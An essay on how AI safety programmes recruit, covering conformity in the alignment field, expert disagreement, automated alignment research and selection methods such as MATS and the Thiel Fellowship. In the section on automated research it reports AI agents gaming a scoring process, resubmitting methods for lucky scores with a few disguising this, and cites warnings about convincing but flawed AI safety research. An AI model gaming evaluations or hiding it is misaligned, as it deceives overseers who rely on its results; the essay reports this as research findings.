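MATS tells prospective applicants that it wants people who are committed to its mission and familiar with the main arguments about AI risk. It also recommends getting to know the alignment community. This is a reasonable way to avoid training people who only want a job at an AI company. But newcomers who learn the field's arguments and make friends in it before they apply are likely to arrive with similar opinions.

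The fullest account of conformity inside the field comes from Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and who in 2026 published a retrospective on the past decade of alignment research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his claim that the field gave up clarity in thinking about very capable AI "for conformity to the ML ontology", meaning the concepts of mainstream machine learning. Early members of the field thought in their own terms about what intelligent systems might want. Ngo argues that as they sought recognition from established researchers, they increasingly chose projects those researchers could understand and respect.

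He thinks money reinforced this. By his account, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A staff member there justified limiting MIRI's funding partly on the grounds that few mainstream AI researchers supported its theoretical work. A single large funder can narrow a field even if its staff are wise and honest, because researchers who need grants will learn what it tends to fund.

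A later post in the series, *What just happened?* (2026), describes an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people, which Ngo says he has felt too. When he reread an old post questioning the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found he had downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is horrified at how "sycophantic" he used to be.

Ngo also discusses Paul Christiano, whose original ideas shaped much of modern alignment research. Ngo can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, although he believes Christiano privately opposed its strategy of building larger language models. Even original thinkers can disagree with a plan and say nothing in public, and an outsider would find it hard to tell their silence from agreement.

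If Ngo is right, people in AI safety learn much of their conformity within the field. Recruiting free spirits from less prestigious universities would not prevent this, because they too would come to depend on the same funders, employers and friends.

His account relies heavily on memory and on his reading of other people's motives. He now works on agent foundations, the theoretical approach that MIRI pioneered, so he has an interest in concluding that the field neglected it. LessWrong readers also gave Wentworth's harsh post a high score, which suggests that people there are willing to disagree. But disagreeing on a forum carries little risk, whereas the people Ngo describes were afraid of damaging relationships with companies that had money, jobs and influence over the technology.

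### The unconventional founders made mistakes too

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the early discussions of alignment, replied that Ngo was too generous to the founders when he praised the early community's intellectual clarity. Dai pointed out that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with its own small team, which might include only one philosopher. He concluded that people in general are bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception.

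Ngo seems to have accepted part of this, since *What just happened?* refers readers to Dai's comment and acknowledges that MIRI had wanted to build such a system. He defended MIRI by arguing that its plan began with theoretical research and so could fail without doing much damage. Others doubt that MIRI still held to the plan by 2016.

Dai's example matters because MIRI is close to what critics of elite recruitment say they want. Its founders had few credentials and ignored academic fashion. They saw the importance of AI safety long before most professors did, but that didn't make them good at deciding what to do about it.

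Such a group can also develop its own conformity. Some researchers think that when MIRI's leaders announced they no longer expected to succeed, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was hopeless. Those people were deferring to founders who had refused to defer to anyone. Wentworth's proposal has a similar risk. He wants physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which would protect them from its fashions, but they might develop their own.

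Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's most successful recruiting tool was a long story about a scientifically minded Harry Potter, which had no prestige. He says it worked much better than approaching famous people for attracting those who could think clearly about alignment. He doesn't count how many such people either method attracted, and his judgment of who thinks clearly may partly reflect who agrees with him. Still, the example suggests that recruiters can reach unusual people by publishing something that only they would want to read.

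### Does the field have a paradigm yet?

The case for recruiting unconventional people is strongest if AI safety has no settled methods. Researchers disagree about how much work is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, however, guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done.

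*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement more directly. An AI model wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterward, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments they felt strongly confident about. It reached 77 percent in the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which included only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points.

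This much disagreement among experts suggests that AI safety lacks common standards, but the figure of 53 percent can't prove on its own that the field is preparadigmatic. One model wrote all the proposals, so many of them may have been about equally good. Some disagreements arose only because a researcher had misread a proposal. Reviewers in established sciences also often disagree.

Other parts of the field look much more settled. Researchers have standard tests for several ways AI systems misbehave, including deceiving users, flattering them and obeying harmful instructions. They broadly agree about what counts as an improvement on these tests, though they may disagree about whether it will matter for far more capable systems. AI safety therefore seems to be partly preparadigmatic, and its need for unconventional people depends on which part a recruiter is hiring for.

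### What happened when AI did the research

AI has begun to do research in the more settled parts of AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small AI model out of the behaviour, tested it and shared the result with the others. Teams had up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten failures they were given, and the improvement carried over to a test they had not seen.

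For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The contest was uneven because the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts.

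A second comparison is more relevant to recruitment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, which the agents were free to refine or abandon, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so the human choice of direction added nothing measurable. The researchers may not have been the best in the field, but all had written a paper on at least one of the failures.

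The agents were conformist. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which already dominated the published research. Their range of ideas tended to narrow slightly as they worked, but their results kept improving. Teams that explored more widely did not do better.

Chen and colleagues also tried to force the agents to be original by rejecting any method that another AI model did not rate as new enough. On sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. In wider tests of behaviour, the more novel method did worse than the ordinary one on sycophancy, but a similar experiment on power-seeking produced a much better method. Originality sometimes helped, but the agents had made steady progress without it.

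### Does choosing problems now matter more?

These results suggest a reason to recruit original people. If AI can solve well-specified problems, the scarce skill will be deciding which problems are worth solving. The field would then need more people who can come up with new questions and fewer who reliably finish assigned work, the kind elite universities are best at finding.

AI models seem worse than people at judging proposals. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs of proposals, while other researchers agreed on an estimated 77 percent. Two other leading models performed near chance.

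With only 92 pairs, however, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question. If so, a better prompt might remove much of the gap.

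The benchmark also measures agreement with experienced researchers and cannot show whether they are right. If Wentworth is correct that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, a model with excellent judgment would disagree with many of these researchers and score poorly. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

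A much larger test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different conclusion. It gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025, asked them to propose new projects in four areas of computer science, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people published in 2026. By its measure, the proposals matched the human papers only 18 percent as well as the human papers matched one another. But the proposals matched far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the method and the research plan.

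A proposal might be better than anything people have published, so matching the crowd isn't the same as having good taste. To check whether the unusual proposals were better, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews, so they were probably weak rather than ahead of their time.

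These findings count against the argument that people should specialise in choosing problems, because the agents were fairly good at finding the problems people were working on but poor at finding a promising way to solve them. However, none of the four areas was AI safety, and the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are built to be cheap rather than to be the most capable. Stronger models might do better at both tasks. The test also did not show whether the agents could find an important problem that nobody was working on, the skill a preparadigmatic field most needs.

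The argument is also too general, because AI makes choosing a good direction less important wherever people can measure success. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips it used for experiments, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, less than the $1,200 cost of one researcher thinking for eight hours. A laboratory can therefore try dozens of ideas and keep whichever works, so it needs less skill in picking the right one beforehand.

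Judgment matters more where there is no good measure of success. Someone had to decide that deception and sycophancy were worth testing for, and find or build the tests, before the agents could improve anything. Chen and colleagues note that if a failure is new or rare, the agents have no target to optimize for. People therefore still have to notice dangers that no benchmark covers, and this seems to be where original people could contribute most.

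It would be a mistake to hire only for that ability. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. Even on measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few disguised what they were doing.

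Finding such errors takes technical knowledge and the patience to read the thousandth result as carefully as the first. A checker must also be willing to tell colleagues that a popular result is wrong. Conscientious graduates of elite universities should be well suited to this careful reading, but if Ngo is right about the field's fear of criticism, some may find it harder to speak up.

Recruiters also have to consider how long any human advantage over AI will last. An undergraduate who joins a student club now may need several years of study before doing independent research. Baig and colleagues think newer models could judge proposals as well as people by then. Recruiters can therefore be fairly confident that AI safety needs people with good judgment now, but much less confident that it will need the same kind of judgment when today's students finish their training.

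## What happens when recruiters select for originality directly?

Recruiters who want people who can notice dangers that no benchmark covers could test for that ability themselves instead of relying on admissions offices to select for it. Several programmes already choose people by their ideas, projects or test work and mostly ignore their degrees. If these programmes reliably find better people, the critics' fourth claim is right.

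### Paid to drop out

The best-known of these programmes is the Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel started in 2011. It pays people aged 22 or younger to skip or leave college and spend two years on their own project. The grant was originally $100,000 and is now $250,000 (Thiel Foundation, 2026). Danielle Strachman, who helped run the programme in its early years, explains in Bizplan's *The Thiel Fellowship* that it selects people rather than ideas because fellows often have to change projects.

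The Thiel Fellowship had backed 271 people by early 2024, according to Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal. Arshad (2025), in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, reports that fellows have founded more than 11 companies worth at least $1 billion each. That is roughly one for every 25 fellows, a very high rate. Arshad puts the companies' combined value at over $100 billion, but Figma and Scale AI may account for as much as two thirds of that, and the fellow who co-founded Scale AI left in 2016.

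The Thiel Fellow who has mattered most to AI safety is probably Chris Olah, who won the fellowship in 2012. He became a leading researcher on what happens inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He has no university degree, so a recruiter who required one would have missed him.

Many other fellows did less well. Thiel admits that some had unrealistic plans, such as mining asteroids, and the organisers found that some were better at applying for the fellowship than at starting a business. About a quarter went back to college to finish their degrees. The organisers decided they could not take many more than 20 people a year, because a larger group would include more people who needed training, which the organisers are not good at providing.

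The fellowship's record doesn't show whether it picked the right people or helped those it picked, because there is no comparison group. In *Smart and under 20*, a LessWrong discussion of Thiel's plan, one reader suggested following the runners-up. They would have been easy to find, since about 80 finalists presented their ideas to judges in San Francisco in 2011, according to Newsweek's *You're dropping out of Yale?* (2017). But if the fellowship made no difference and the runners-up were just as talented, we would expect only about two of the 56 or so who lost to have founded a billion-dollar company. That is too few to learn much from, so researchers would need runners-up from many years, and nobody seems to have followed them.

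According to an opinion piece in the Sun Journal, Rhodes scholars and students in college business incubators have been far less successful as young entrepreneurs than the fellows. This comparison is rougher because most Rhodes scholars never try to start a company.

The Thiel Fellowship is also a poor test of recruiting away from elite universities, because Thiel has largely recruited from the universities he criticises, using different criteria. Gong and Kukulowicz (2024), in *Five Harvard Students Just Won $100,000 From Peter Thiel*, report that five of that year's 20 fellows came from Harvard. Figma's founder, an earlier fellow, left Brown.

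### Emergent Ventures

The economist Tyler Cowen runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at George Mason University. Applicants write only 1,500 words. In the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, Cowen says he works with pen, paper and piles of printed applications at home. He sends many proposals to experts for comment but makes every decision himself. The programme had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects by May 2021, according to George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021). The winners in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 49th cohort* (2025) range from a 14-year-old working on robotics to an economist with a Stanford doctorate.

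Cowen has said that people can win a grant without connections. But in a questionnaire for funders, he also said that he deliberately doesn't advertise, and that people, usually previous winners, recommend projects to him almost every day. *Tyler Cowen and the Lamplight Model of Talent Curation* argues that much of the selection happens through his blog, which puts off many readers but attracts loyal ones who think as he does. This keeps applications few enough for one person to read. It also means that someone whose originality Cowen's readers would not appreciate may never hear of the programme.

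Emergent Ventures publishes its winners' names and projects, which show how varied the winners are but not how well they do. Nobody seems to have compared the winners with the applicants it rejected, and the same is true of the Thiel Fellowship.

### Fellowships that set a task

Some AI safety programmes admit people by their work. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, takes fellows through MATS but runs his own selection. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, applicants in 2025 spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task. About 32 then did five weeks of paid research, and the best eight or so continued for another 12 weeks. Anthropic's fellowship requires neither a doctorate nor machine-learning experience, and over 40 percent of its first cohort joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a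 fellow describes being accepted without machine-learning experience into a group run by OpenAI's safety team.

According to a MATS announcement, 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded start-ups in the area. But applicants already want to work in AI safety, and some would have done so without the program.

MATS (2026), the evaluation of MATS's selection process, also examines whether the program's tests work. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on a standard coding test about 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. The evaluation recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

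That may go too far, because MATS used coding scores to choose fellows, and selecting on those scores could hide a real benefit of coding ability (Berkson's paradox). To find out, MATS would have to admit some people without looking at their scores.

In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the information extracted from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated fellows on skill in their subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. They did not rate originality separately, so even a perfect prediction of their scores might not identify the most original fellows.

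One part of the application could even select against original thinkers. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants for summer 2026 ranked risks from AI, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order to find people who cared about AI safety for the right reasons. The evaluation recommends keeping the score as a low-effort screen. But someone who had thought hard about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion would score as badly as someone who hadn't thought about them at all.

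### Is conscientiousness overrated?

Cowen and the investor Daniel Gross defend a more personal way of choosing people in their book Talent (2022). They accept that conscientiousness matters in most jobs, calling it "the single best predictor of overall job performance" (quoted in Wagen 2022, *Book Review*). But they are mainly interested in people who generate new ideas or start new institutions, and they suspect that conscientiousness is overrated for leaders and creators.

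*Notes on the book Talent* quotes several reasons to be cautious about selecting for conscientiousness. Conscientious people may enjoy a familiar routine so much that they pile up work for its own sake, and they aren't always bold. They are also rarely bargains, because employers already value conscientiousness. Interviewers find conscientiousness hard to detect, because nearly every candidate knows to fake it.

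Only the point about routine and boldness is a reason to think that conscientious people do less original work. The point about bargains applies to an investor looking for undervalued people, but less to a fellowship that pays everyone the same stipend. Cowen and Gross also admire "stamina", the energy to keep working towards a goal, which overlaps with what many psychologists call conscientiousness. They seem to want people who work extremely hard on the right thing, and such people can be very conscientious.

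Research on hiring gives conscientiousness less weight than Cowen and Gross do. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that conscientiousness has a correlation with job performance, known as validity, of 0.21. Validity is 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules.

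These figures are lower than earlier ones because earlier researchers usually adjusted theirs upwards by too much. The adjustment was meant to allow for the narrower range of scores among people whom employers had already selected. But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees, whose employers had rarely used the test in question to hire them, so their range of scores had hardly narrowed.

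Openness to experience, which tends to go with creativity, has a validity of only 0.06 for predicting ordinary job performance, the outcome these studies measure. It could still help recruiters find original people. The low validity shows that job performance and originality are different things, so we can't assume that a tool that predicts one well will predict the other.

Cowen and Gross prefer spontaneous conversation to planned interview questions, but unstructured interviews have a validity of only 0.19. If an employer uses them to hire the top tenth of candidates, the new employees will perform on average 0.33 standard deviations better than the candidates as a whole, compared with 0.74 for structured interviews. Cowen and Gross reply that the discouraging studies mostly involved unskilled interviewers and dull entry-level jobs. This could be true, but they need evidence that skilled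 interviewers do better.

Gross's own experience suggests otherwise. He was a partner at Y Combinator, which funds new companies. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Gross and Tyler Talk Talent* (2022), he recalls that the partners informally voted for the best start-ups in each group and were almost always wrong. The partners were clever and had plenty of practice, and they were choosing among companies they had already decided to fund.

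### Comparing the tools

The table compares five ways to look for original people. The costs are rough guesses, and the correlations all come from Sackett and colleagues' review of ordinary jobs.

| Tool | Evidence that it predicts later performance | Cost per candidate | How applicants can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | One or two hours of staff time | Rehearse likely questions |
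| Work sample or research task | 0.33 | An hour to mark, and up to 20 hours for the applicant | Get help from a friend or an AI model |
| Past independent projects | 0.38 for scored questionnaires about past experience, which is only indirect evidence | An hour or more to read properly | Buy coaching or exaggerate their own part |
| Creativity test | Weak and mixed | A few minutes | Practise, or ask an AI model if nobody is watching |
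| Open online problem | Little direct evidence | Expensive to design, then cheap if a computer can check answers | Share answers or use an AI model |

Structured interviews look best for ordinary jobs, but their validity varies widely between workplaces. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023) points out that interviews and work samples are methods that employers can use to measure almost any quality. Adding structure to an interview about reliability won't make it find original people. A recruiter who wants people with good judgment could ask every candidate what is wrong with the same well-regarded safety paper. At least two people should score the answers separately, because experienced safety researchers often disagree about which research is promising.

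Research tasks resemble the job most closely, but they take a lot of time. If all 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had done a 16-hour task, they would have spent about 35,000 hours, or more than 17 working years. People with jobs or children would also have found it harder to take part. Nanda's five weeks of paid work are fairer to applicants and much harder to fake, but the programme pays for about 20 weeks of someone's time for every fellow it chooses.

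AI models make unsupervised tasks less reliable. MATS's test of research taste has a separate result, "Cheated", for applicants who misused AI tools. The test may also add little. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, it improved the prediction of who got in only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. That analysis can't show whether the test would have identified better researchers.

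A past project is better evidence of originality when the applicant both chose and solved the problem. In the MATS evaluation, an applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor of mentors' ratings. But selecting on publications favours people who have already had a good supervisor, and a polished project may owe a lot to money and free time. Asking applicants why they abandoned an earlier approach would help show who did the thinking.

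Creativity tests are cheap but hard to recommend. The psychologist Mark Runco and his colleagues followed up people who had taken a well-known set of these tests at school fifty years earlier. The test scores were related to creative achievements in people's private lives but not to publicly recognised ones.

Recruiters can reach people with no credentials by posting open problems. Huyen's *What signals companies look for in candidates* describes an informal poll in which more than half of 2,458 people chose public code or results in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions as the most important sign of a good machine-learning engineer. Only 10 percent chose the name of a university. Huyen warns that respondents may have picked the answers they wanted to be true. An open problem is most useful when solving it would be valuable in itself, because the sponsor gains something even if the winner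 never does good work again. But the sponsor has to find the problem, so a contest can't easily test whether entrants can find good problems themselves.

### How a sign of originality becomes a credential

A sign of originality is informative only while unoriginal people don't copy it. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are highly original. Eight of these ten have built something strange in their spare time, as have 9 of the other 90, so nearly half of the people with strange projects are highly original. If recruiters start to reward such projects, ambitious applicants will hear about it, and perhaps 45 of the other 90 will have one. Then only 15 percent of the people with strange projects will be highly original, hardly better than the 10 percent recruiters would get by choosing at random.

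Dropping out of college on a Thiel Fellowship has already become a credential that people compete for. The fellowship received 430 applications in its first year and 2,800 for its 2015 class, when it admitted 0.7 percent of applicants, according to Quartz's *Dreams of entrepreneurial success are luring students away from college*. 1517 Fund's *How to Apply to the Thiel Fellowship* now coaches applicants to find recommenders, consult a current fellow and update their applications regularly. Arshad writes that Thiel's approval gives founders credibility that college can't. *Peter Thiel's $100,000 Offer to Skip College Is More Popular Than Ever* (2024) reports that even Boyan Slat, a fellow who founded an organisation to clean up the oceans, worries about making it "such a prestigious move to drop out".

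Investors have also copied each other's ideas of what a promising founder looks like. Gross recalls that after Mark Zuckerberg succeeded with Facebook, investors spent several years looking for awkward young men in hooded sweatshirts. They then had to recognise Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who was nothing like Zuckerberg.

Recruiters can slow applicants' efforts to fake originality by changing their questions and by rewarding things that are hard to produce without the ability they want. Finding a serious mistake in a published proof, for example, takes much more skill than wearing a hooded sweatshirt. Keeping the criteria secret also works for a while, but it favours applicants who know someone at the organisation.

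### Backing the wrong unconventional people

Assessors looking for original people may choose people who are merely odd. Gross likes to ask candidates for a good conspiracy theory. Cowen thinks an interest in such theories goes with creativity, and it may, but many people who connect unrelated facts are wrong. *Notes on the book Talent* similarly argues that questions like the one Cowen habitually asks, about which browser tabs a candidate has open, favour people who can invent something that sounds good on the spot.

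Recruiters who select for originality should expect more failures, even if they are good at recognizing it. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied biologists with long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which chooses people instead of projects and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, but also more flops. They already had excellent records, so students with only an unusual idea would probably fail more often.

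The extra failures matter less when each one wastes little. A small grant that leads nowhere wastes only money, but an unproductive fellow at MATS also takes up a mentor's time and a place that someone else could have used. A short paid trial lets a programme try more people and stop early when the work isn't going well.

Careful experts can make the opposite mistake and reject new ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to experts at a leading medical school, who did not know who had written them. The experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own specialities. They may have been right that some of the novel proposals were unlikely to work. But proposals that seemed similar in quality still differed in novelty, so a committee that relies on expert scores will probably fund too few unusual ideas.

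The experts were harsh about work in their own specialities, which suggests that assessors don't always prefer work that resembles theirs, though they may still prefer people who resemble them. Cowen's readers think like him, Thiel's friends judged the finalists, and MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted who got in better than other references did. Such references may be accurate, but outsiders can't easily get them.

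Averaging scores makes it harder for a divisive candidate to succeed. Suppose five assessors each give a conventional applicant 7 out of 10, while an unusual applicant gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4. The conventional applicant wins with an average of 7 to 6.6. A programme could instead let each assessor choose one person a year without the others' agreement. This would keep the main advantage of Cowen's method, that nobody can veto a strange but promising applicant, without relying on one person's taste.

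### Where should recruiters look?

AI safety groups could stop targeting elite universities, keep targeting them but assess candidates differently, or search more widely. The first option has the weakest case, because able people are concentrated at these universities and no results, including Thiel's, show that recruiters do better by avoiding them. Fortune (2026) reports that the founders of billion-dollar start-ups still come overwhelmingly from American universities such as Stanford and Harvard, though investors' preferences may partly explain this.

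Changing the test takes little extra effort because recruiters already visit these campuses. They could advertise a difficult problem in the mathematics and physics departments as well as in the effective altruism clubs, which would also fit Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists. But this would not reach able people who never applied to an elite university.

Screening people with an automated ability test can greatly reduce the staff time needed to search outside the elite universities. In the earlier model of a million people, someone both very able and highly original is far rarer there. Suppose a recruiter first gives everyone the test, which takes a minute of staff time per person, and then spends two hours assessing each person who does well. If both stages worked perfectly, finding one very able and highly original person would take about 33 hours at the elite universities and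 38 hours elsewhere, compared with about 74 and 1,400 hours without the test. Real tests make mistakes, and many people outside the elite universities would never hear about the opportunity, so the true gap between the two groups is probably wider.

It seems best to keep recruiting at elite universities with a better test, and to spend some money on an open search that uses the same test. Assessors should not see where applicants studied, but the programme should record it to learn whether the open search finds people as good as those from elite universities. The programme should also track the applicants it narrowly rejects. MATS could begin with the 63 or so people on its waiting list for summer 2026.
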